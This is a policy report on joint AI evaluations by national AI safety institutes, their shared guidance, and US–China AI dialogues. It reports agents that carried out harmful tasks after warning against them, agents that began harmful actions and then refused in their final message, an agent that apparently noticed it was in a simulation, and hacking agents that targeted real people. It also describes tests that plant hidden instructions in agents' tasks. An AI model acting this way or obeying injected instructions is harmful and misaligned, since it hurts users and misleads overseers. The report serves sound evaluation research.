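Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Model A passed about 46% of its tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged about 23%. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, in which the models only had to answer questions. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that safeguards trained on conversation protect less well once a model can act.

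A low pass rate does not always mean dangerous behaviour. Agents failed innocent tasks when they refused them or could not operate the tools, which happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team put this down to their poor ability to follow instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. South Korea and France both recommended splitting up the overall pass rate, South Korea by reporting refusals separately and France by looking at each type of task by itself.

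The institutes also learned to read the whole record of what an agent did. South Korean annotators found agents that warned against a task but carried it out anyway, and others that started a harmful action and then refused in their final message. Someone who read only that message would have marked the second group as safe. A few agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity for a social security application and added that it was crucial to use "such simulations" responsibly.

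### Agents that hack

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two other open-weight models, E and F. They used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges that the Shanghai AI Laboratory also used in 2025, and InterCode, a set of 79 easier ones. CAISI wrote the version of CyBench they ran, so the exercise depended on American work although it had no American participant.

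The three institutes first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts at each task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on CyBench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. Success rates differed much more between benchmarks than between models. Switching to either of two alternative prompts or removing a single tool had no clear effect in the main statistical analysis.

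Doubling the token budget hardly helped either. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on CyBench, but it had mostly been repeating itself, and it just kept doing so when given more tokens. Seah and colleagues warned that this finding might not hold for more capable models. UK AISI's 2026 network tests suggest that it doesn't, since the newest models made good use of a far larger budget.

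### How one model gets two scores

The three exercises suggest where to look for the cause when two institutes both test the same model competently but get different results.

They should start with the prompt. Say that a reading test asks who proposed a theory, and the correct answer is "Charles Darwin". The first institute tells the model to reply with the name only, and it does. The second gives no such instruction and gets "It was Charles Darwin". SQuAD2.0 scores the overlap in words, using precision *P* (the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) and recall *R* (the share of the correct answer that the model gave):

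F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The short reply scores 1. The longer one has *P* = 2/4 and *R* = 2/2, so it scores only 0.67, although both replies contain the correct answer. Differences like this may explain part of the gap between the American and British scores in the pilot.

The next suspect is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A model gives every possible next token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, and the temperature *T* determines how these scores become probabilities:

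pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

When a model chooses between two candidate tokens whose raw scores differ by 2, it picks the weaker one about 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.55 and 15% of the time at 1.15. These choices add up over a long task. Between those two temperatures, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39%, although it tried more than twice as many different commands. The change hardly affected Model F, probably because its other settings already ruled out unlikely tokens. In their closing recommendations, Seah and colleagues mistakenly name Model F as the one that got worse. South Korea also varied Model A's temperature in the fraud and leakage tasks and found no significant effect, so the effect of temperature can depend on the test.

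The two institutes may also count attempts differently. If a model has an even chance of solving any given task and gets ten attempts at each, an institute that reports the share of successful attempts will give it 50%. One that counts a task as solved after a single success will give it 99.9%, since the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.5¹⁰. Real models are less extreme, but Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the InterCode tasks, and Model E did so for 49%. The result of a single attempt at each of these tasks would have depended partly on luck. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

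Models sometimes failed because of faults in the test setup. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten attempts. The testers examined one of these attempts and found that the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. An institute with a better-configured test machine might well rate the same model as more dangerous.

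Removing tools hurt performance less, because the models found workarounds. When the testers took away the Python tool, the models ran Python through the command line. This used 13 times as many tokens for Model E on InterCode and 120 times as many for Model F, so an institute with a tight budget could see a drop in performance that one with a larger budget would not.

Translation creates problems of its own, especially for agents, because the tools have to match the task. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent may fail because of the mismatch. In one Hindi task, one agent translated the names into English and failed, while the other left them unchanged and succeeded. South Korea compared 239 results in English with the same cases in Korean. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 cases, and did the reverse in only 9. That difference is too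 lopsided to be chance, but it does not show whether the agent, the translation or the annotators were responsible.

Human graders can also be inconsistent. The Kenyan team found that the stronger agent resisted hidden instructions in all 13 of the fraud tasks that contained them, while the Japanese team passed it on about 3 of 13 in Japanese. The agent may have behaved differently in the two languages, or the teams may have judged it by different standards, since annotators in the exercise sometimes disagreed about the same transcript. The national appendices also give slightly different pass rates for Model A on the shared English results: 57.1% in the Canadian appendix, 59.5% in the South Korean and 60% in the French, perhaps because the teams treated unclassifiable cases differently.

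Automated grading is even less reliable. In the second exercise, the automated judge disagreed with humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It could miss quite obvious failures. In a French test, it graded a model as having kept the password "Delta012" secret, although the model had said that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012".

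With agents, the disagreement between human graders and automated judges rose to between 15% and 41%, depending on the judge and the language. In the most striking case, Japan's comparison in English, human graders passed the stronger agent 84% of the time on leakage tasks with a hidden instruction, while the automated judge passed it 28% of the time. On innocent but risky tasks, the same judge passed the weaker agent 72% of the time, while humans passed it 28% of the time. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so an institute that checks only the overall score could wrongly conclude that its judge works well.

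### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Taking part in a joint test can mean anything from choosing the models to correcting translations. In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in each exercise from the published reports. This gave 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third. They distinguished between authority over a test's design (what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them) and authority over its infrastructure (computing power and access to models).

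| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Advised on the hacking analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not documented | Led, ran models | Language work |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models, added metrics |
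| France | Not documented | Added a benchmark, language work | Ran models, added tasks |
| South Korea | Not documented | Language work | Ran models, language work |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Advised on the hacking analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Language work | Language work, hacking analysis |
| Kenya | Not documented | Language work | Added tasks, language work, hacking analysis |

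The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Among the other institutes, Australia's did the most testing of its own. In the third exercise, France tried a different model and a rewritten prompt for the judge, and South Korea tested models of different sizes.

Canada and Kenya supplied mainly language knowledge, and Adan and colleagues found no record of either running a model. Kenya's role did grow. In the second exercise it annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, and in the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools they required. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading either part of it, only Kenya didn't also run models.

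Adan and colleagues conclude that participation does not by itself give an institute authority over evaluation. They point out that the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan annotators were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little say over the judges. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which is not a member. They recommend that every participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, have direct access to the models and be free to reuse the tests afterwards.

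The count of 29 records overstates the evidence for this. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so seven of the records contain no information about what the member did. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that documents can't show whether an institute chose a small role or had to accept it. Canada is a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, and may have preferred to contribute what others lacked. Araujo and colleagues had recommended this kind of division of labour for the institutes in 2024.

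The study's concern about independence still seems partly right, because an institute that has never run a test cannot check a partner's result. Kenya would have to trust Singapore's result or find the computing power to repeat the work. With that computing power, it could repeat the second exercise, since both models were open-weight and the prompts are public. Model A in the third exercise was closed, so Kenya would also have to pay for access through the developer's service.

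### Subjects the exercises left out

The joint exercises have given the institutes comparable methods, or at least a good idea of why their methods are not yet comparable. Some of the lessons have gone into the Network's written guidance. The exercises have not produced shared findings on the most dangerous abilities. None of the published results concerns biological or chemical weapons or comes from an unreleased model. The hacking tests come closest to such findings, but they used models that failed about nine in ten attempts at professional-level challenges. In the second and third exercises, the institutes also kept the scores anonymous, so the scores do not show whether a particular model is safe.

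Joint tests are hard to run when they draw on state secrets, because every translator and annotator has to see the tasks. The British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release did cover biology, but the two countries are close allies and each ran its own tests.

The exercises are also getting old. Adan and colleagues, whose search ran to October 2026, found none published after the July 2025 exercise. By October 2026, models could complete UK AISI's entire simulated network attack, so the July 2025 results on hacking are a poor guide to current risks. The exercise's advice on broken test machines and unreliable judges still applies.

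No Chinese institute took part in any of the three joint exercises. Australia analyzed the Mandarin results in the third. The technical obstacles to including a Chinese partner seem small, at least for public benchmarks, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses Inspect and CyBench. Its scores are not directly comparable with the Network's because the models and settings differed. In the pilot, three friendly institutes had to exchange code and logs and read transcripts together to understand a gap of a few points on school mathematics, and a comparison with Shanghai would probably take at least as much work.

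## What the institutes have agreed in writing

The institutes put some of what they had learned from joint testing into two public documents, which the Network issued in February and July 2026. By then the Network had changed its name and talked less about safety. Pairs of governments have also signed agreements on matters the Network's documents leave out, such as staff exchanges and secret information.

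### The Network without "safety"

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network had the same ten members as a year earlier. Britain became Network Coordinator, a role that includes leading work on shared guidance.

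The official reasons for renaming the Network were the members' "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke mainly about trust, which his government considers vital to getting people to use AI. The government's press release uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name and does not mention risk.

The Network dropped "safety" from its name after the British and American institutes had renamed themselves, as Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. In May 2026, NIST also took "safety" out of the name of its consortium of companies and universities, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Before the Network changed its name, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*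 (2025) argued that Britain had turned away from safety to align itself with American priorities.

There is good evidence that safety became less prominent, at least in public. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) had safety in its title, and according to NIST, the Network's first meeting in November 2024 came with a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. The 2025 announcement had nothing comparable.

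A more favourable explanation is that the members could still agree on measurement. The EU's AI Office regulates AI companies, while CAISI has instructions to resist foreign regulation of American technology. They are unlikely to agree on how much risk is acceptable, but both need to know whether a test score is right. The official announcements do not give this reason, though it fits the members' mandates. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, still counted the renamed Network among the most tangible results of the AI summits. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups.

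CAISI describes its aims in more national terms than its British counterpart does. NIST said in February 2026 that, besides promoting American values, CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for international methods that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". NIST called the members' agreement "preliminary" and pointed out that much of it resembled CAISI's own work. A Chinese scientist could find support in the members' statements for seeing the Network as either a scientific body or a Western bloc.

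### Eight points of agreement

The February document, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, is a short summary of the San Diego discussions. It lists eight areas of consensus:

- Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use. (The American and British institutes had chosen differently in the 2024 pilot.)
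- They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately, so that a reader can see, say, that they worked hard to get the best out of a model on hacking but not on biology.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists such as ministers.
- They should state the uncertainty in their results and make tests realistic.
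- They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in English may fail elsewhere.

Most of this list is uncontroversial, but it is useful as a common standard for criticism. For example, an institute that publishes a score without a margin of error has departed from a practice its own government endorsed.

### From an objective to a result

The more detailed document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which the members completed in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It builds on draft guidelines from NIST. It is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, and assumes that they use existing tests and score the answers with software. To illustrate the steps, suppose a tester wants to measure a new model's knowledge of chemistry.

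The tester first decides what the test is for, because a company choosing an assistant for its laboratory needs a different test from a government worried about nerve agents. The tester then defines exactly what to measure. "Answering graduate-level chemistry questions" is a better definition than "chemistry ability" because it limits what the tester can claim afterwards. A high score would not show that the model can guide someone through an experiment.

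The tester then surveys the available tests and reads some of the questions. If all the leading models score about 95%, the test is "saturated" and no longer shows differences between them. If the questions are online, they may have been in the model's training data. Human scores are also useful for comparison, because a score of 60% is more impressive if professional chemists get 40% than if they get 90%.

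Software can reliably mark multiple-choice answers, but longer answers usually need an automated judge, and the tester should compare a sample of its marks with human ones. The guidance warns that automation tempts testers to measure whatever a machine can mark easily. A tester comparing two models should mark them in the same way but need not always give them the same prompt. To find out the best each model can do, the tester should give each a prompt that suits it.

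Finding that prompt is part of "capability elicitation", the work of getting a model to show the abilities it has. The danger is that a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises will end up with one that suits only those questions. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for first experiments;
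- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving the prompt and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the tester leaves alone until the final run.

This protection has a price. With 200 chemistry questions, the tester might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

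1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the model gets 70% right, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 46 questions and 6 with all 200. A footnote in the guidance says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more than the percentages, so a tester with few questions should probably use fewer of them for tuning.

The tester also has to record the settings, including whether the model's safeguards were on. Otherwise, if the model refuses a fifth of the chemistry questions, a reader may mistake the refusals for a lack of knowledge. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, and running each question several times shows by how much.

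Before the full run, the tester should try a small one to catch mistakes, and should keep complete logs that record the exact versions of the model and the test. A model may look up the answers online, or behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. The company hosting the model may also be running a degraded version. The tester can check for this by comparing the results with the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 in May 2026.

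The guidance has no chapter on reporting and doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators have to rely on the February principles for both. An evaluator following both documents might report that the model answered 70% of 46 graduate-level chemistry questions correctly, plus or minus 13 percentage points, with its safeguards on and a prompt tuned on other questions.

### Agents and other open questions

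The guidance excludes many of the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. Of the three joint exercises, only the 2024 pilot is clearly within its scope, since the second tested safeguards and the third tested agents.

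Starting with simple tests is practical because new evaluators will probably run those first. Testing an agent also means testing the software around the model and the isolated environment in which it acts. In February the members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but they did not agree on how. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute has since published advice on building realistic test environments and on judging how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. The Network now plans to agree on further guidance, especially on agents.

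The delay is awkward because badly designed tests can do the most damage when they involve agents. The July guidance advises testers to prevent cheating by disabling internet access where it is not essential. That month UK AISI, the Network's coordinator, gave hacking agents internet access, and some of them targeted real people. UK AISI did not break the guidance, which excludes such tests, and it may have considered the access essential. But the members had no agreed rules for this kind of test.

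Two other institutes took up questions from February. Canada's institute argued that testers should publish as much as they can about their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as questions on chemical weapons or details of new jailbreaks. France's institute advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. They can then start with a cheap test and continue only if it finds something.

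The members also left open how flexible report templates should be, and whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how an ability could lead to real harm. The second question matters more for cooperation with China, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory bases its yellow lines on such explanations. A British minister therefore could not tell from a shared scoring method alone whether a Chinese yellow result was cause for concern.

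### Agreements between two governments

Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, but would only "explore" staff exchanges. The announcements went further than the summary. The subheading of the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presents staff exchanges as settled, though the text below it says "exploring". The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the institutes would share access to models, which the summary does not mention.

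The two institutes have done much of the technical work. They ran the promised joint test as a pilot in 2024, and the July guidance cites a paper they wrote together on analysing test logs.

A second agreement, from September 2025, is a wider technology deal that includes the institutes. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* gives them a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" and lists staff exchanges among its aims. It creates no legal obligations and commits no money. In December the United States suspended the deal after pressing Britain for concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The suspension became public less than a week after Britain announced its new role in the Network. The institutes kept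 working together, perhaps because the 2025 text did not change earlier agreements.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises cooperation on security standards, regular exchanges about the abilities of frontier models, and more information sharing. Sensitive reports may go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two countries agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations but did not commit to them.

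The 2026 announcement is weaker on staff than the one two years earlier. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two sides said they "will put measures in place" for secondments and share computing power. The 2026 announcement does not mention shared computing power or say whether any secondments took place. However, Canada has pledged $1 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, a research programme on making AI systems behave as intended, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

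The Five Eyes clause is the main new element. It offers a way to handle secrecy, since the alliance already has secure channels and rules for classified material. But six of the Network's ten members are outside the alliance, including Japan, Singapore and France. If the most serious findings go through Five Eyes channels, the Network will have an inner and an outer circle. Araujo and colleagues proposed a similar structure in 2024, but here membership of an intelligence alliance would decide who belongs to each circle.

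The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) expressly does not authorise the exchange of classified information. It is unusually specific about procedure, giving the two countries 30 days to name the responsible officials and 180 days to write a workplan, but either can leave with six months' notice and neither has to spend anything. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026, which the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says could lead to staff exchanges. Canada and South Korea signed an agreement in July (Khan, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*, 2026).

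| Agreement | Promised or intended | Only possible or to be explored | Already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain–US, April 2024 | Shared evaluation methods, a joint test, information sharing | Staff exchanges | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1 and Kimi K3; a joint paper |
| Britain–US, September 2025 | Best practice in measurement, staff exchanges | – | Technical work continued despite the suspension |
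| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Named officials and a workplan | Joint research, information and staff exchanges | Research on deepfakes, before signing |
| Britain–Australia, May 2026 | Sharing information and research findings | Staff exchanges | Joint hacking tests in July 2025, before signing |
| Britain–Canada, October 2026 | Work on standards, information sharing, regular technical exchanges | Staff exchanges, coordinated evaluations | Joint tests through the Network, before the renewal |

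### How far the texts reflect practice

Several of these agreements describe cooperation that already existed. Britain and Australia tested hacking agents together ten months before they signed an agreement, so institutes can work together without one. A memorandum may still make joint work easier to defend in a budget negotiation or after a change of minister.

The Network's texts also suggest which members have influence. The July guidance refers repeatedly to NIST's guidelines and recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, so the three institutes that led the 2024 pilot seem to have shaped much of the common method. Their methods therefore have less independent support than the agreement's ten signatures suggest.

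Neither document assigns anyone to check whether members follow their own advice, but outsiders can compare the advice with the test reports that institutes publish. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 matches the advice well, although it appeared before the July guidance. The principle of openness covers how to report an evaluation but does not oblige an institute to publish one. CAISI could therefore have withheld some assessments, as press reports cited by Khanna claim it did, without contradicting the consensus.

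The agreements also do not bind the companies that own the models. The British-American memorandum allows the institutes to share information only as far as laws and contracts permit, so a developer's contract with one institute could keep its results from the other. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI's way of working, which depends on early access to models, has been under threat. Neither memorandum gave Britain a right to the models that the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold in September 2026.

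## What the record of international dialogues shows

None of these agreements includes China. Scientists and officials from China and the West discuss AI risk mainly in dialogues, which range from small gatherings of researchers to meetings between presidents.

An institute can help a dialogue by supplying evidence. UK AISI, for example, can show how many of the 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack a model completed, which is more specific than a diplomat's report that experts are worried about AI and hacking. Testers can also help draft agreements. A ban on "dangerous" models needs a definition that two countries would apply in the same way, and it takes someone who runs tests to write one.

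A state-backed institute can also host a meeting, and Chinese scientists can take its invitation as a sign that their government doesn't object. During the talks, its staff can try out ideas that their government can later disown. Afterwards, they can explain the conclusions to officials at home. This work depends more on connections than on testing ability, so CnAISDA can do it without testers of its own.

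### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together mainly Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers from Canada and the United States, convened the first one with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The participants met four times between October 2023 and July 2025 and published a statement each time.

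| Meeting | State-backed institutes | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed | Registration of models above a certain level of ability; red lines that require shutting a system down; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted | Five specific red lines |
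| Venice, September 2024 | Hosted by a private foundation, the Berggruen Institute | National authorities to handle AI incidents, with a global contingency plan; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a CnAISDA member, co-hosted | Proof of safety before deployment; red lines that others can verify; investment in safer ways of building AI |

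The Western signatories have mostly been university professors, while several Chinese signatories hold senior positions at state-backed institutes. The Chinese signatures suggest that the authorities at least tolerated the statements, but not that they adopted them.

The Beijing meeting produced the most concrete text. Four of its five red lines correspond closely to risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for in 2025:

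| No AI system should… | Shanghai risk area in 2025 |
|---|---|
| copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Self-replication; uncontrolled AI research |
| unduly increase its own power and influence | No separate area |
| substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical risks |
| be able to carry out seriously damaging cyber-attacks by itself | Cyber-attacks |
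| consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines | Deception and scheming |

The laboratory may have taken its list partly from the scientists. But American developers had published plans to test for most of these dangers by the end of 2023, so both groups could have drawn on the same earlier work.

The table also shows why scientists need testers to make a red line usable. Nobody can measure whether a model has increased its power "unduly". The line on cyber-attacks is clearer, but a tester would still have to decide how much damage is serious and how well defended the target must be. UK AISI has found that Claude Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended networks in a simulation. Reasonable people could disagree about whether such a model has crossed the line, and the scientists did not name anyone to decide.

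The choice of host can become a problem later. A year after the Beijing meeting, the United States put the host, the Beijing Academy of AI, on its Entity List, which makes it riskier for American scientists to accept another invitation from the academy.

### CnAISDA in Paris and Shanghai

CnAISDA held its first public event on 11 February 2025, an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised it with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. More than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online, according to the Tsinghua institute's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue Lan, who chaired the event, presented CnAISDA as the body that represents China in dialogue and joint work with AI safety institutes abroad.

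The Institute for AI International Governance names visitors from universities such as Oxford and Berkeley, think tanks such as Brookings and Carnegie, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It names nobody from UK AISI or any other foreign AI safety institute, which does not quite fit its ambition to be accepted as their counterpart. The list may be incomplete, but the institute would have had good reason to mention such visitors.

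Most of the warnings about extreme risk came from the foreign speakers. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called for strict safety tests before deployment, as with new medicines. Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank argued that preventing a loss of control depends on the few countries with the most advanced AI, and that a global network of safety institutes would be a key step. Yao also spoke of AI's risks and said scientists had reached an international consensus. Hu Guodong, who directs an industry ministry laboratory for evaluating AI systems, was the closest to official testing, but he talked about AI in farming, business and healthcare.

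The founding document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is more ambitious than most of the speeches. It calls for early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks, cooperation to keep terrorists from obtaining AI, and a global framework that combines the United Nations with coordination among safety institutes.

In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted several panels with foreign experts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers reports that the panels were well attended and that speakers discussed systemic risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify commitments. Many in the audience were probably hearing about these subjects for the first time. This is a modest benefit, since Chinese officials and engineers are unlikely to ask for tests for a risk they have never heard of.

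### The Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

Institutes have had a more technical role in two international documents. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. It summarises research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. Bengio chairs the report, and UK AISI organises the work as its secretariat. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. China's member was Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

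The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can accept its description of the evidence without agreeing to regulate anything. That is probably why China and the United States could both nominate a member to its advisory panel. The panel could comment on drafts, but independent experts wrote the report and had the final say over its content. This limits how much UK AISI or any government can change the text, although UK AISI, as the secretariat, still has some influence over which questions get attention.

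The Singapore Consensus is narrower and sets research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems after their release. The Singaporean government invited more than 100 researchers to the conference that produced it, held in April 2025 alongside a major machine learning conference. Wired reported that experts from the safety institutes of the United States, Britain, China and several other countries took part.

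The paper highlights research that rivals could do together without giving up an advantage, and compares it to Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information while competing for customers. Staff from American and Chinese bodies could support its list of research questions because doing so committed them only to the view that those questions are important. The list is better evidence of shared technical views than the red lines are, since fewer participants had to worry about politics. But it doesn't show that any two institutes have since worked on one of the questions together.

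### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold them. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is still the clearest commitment on AI that both governments have stated in matching terms.

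Under President Trump, the talks became part of the trade negotiations. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a communication channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi approved the channel and a regular dialogue when they met in Washington later that week.

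The White House published two sentences on the dialogue and one on the channel, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", with another round by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the main points as part of an eight-point consensus. On Trump's new term, "super intelligence", the ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

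The governments did not explain what counts as an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear how serious an event would have to be and what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. The company would first have to notice the break-in and then tell the US government, which no federal law requires it to do. US officials would then have to decide whether to warn the Chinese government before they knew the cause, and someone there would have to understand the warning well enough to tell the hospital what to look for. A channel between the two foreign ministries would only help the governments pass the warning along.

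Trump also limited what the dialogue could do. He told reporters after the summit that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Four months earlier, CAISI had estimated a lead of about eight months over DeepSeek V4. If leaders in Washington discuss China's progress without using their own institute's figures, the institute can do little to supply the talks with evidence.

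### The Shenzhen meeting

The agenda moved closer to the institutes' work on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

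This would suit the institutes well, and they could begin with public material such as the Network's July guidance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports. But Bessent was speaking before the meeting, about what he expected.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

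The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. His two positions are compatible if he rejects worldwide rules but accepts a few bilateral ones.

Bessent gave the most specific account, which concerned the military. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the agreement in two ways. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no major military operation should start without a human. The first is broader. A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break it, but probably not the second.

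Xi's remark about human control is consistent with either version, but it is a general principle and does not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding is at best an early stage of an agreement, since one side describes it in two ways and the other only in general terms.

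In their public accounts of the meeting, Trump, Bessent and Xinhua do not report any exchange of testing methods. It is also unclear whether AI specialists from the two countries met separately in Shenzhen. The next obvious occasion to announce such a meeting would be the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

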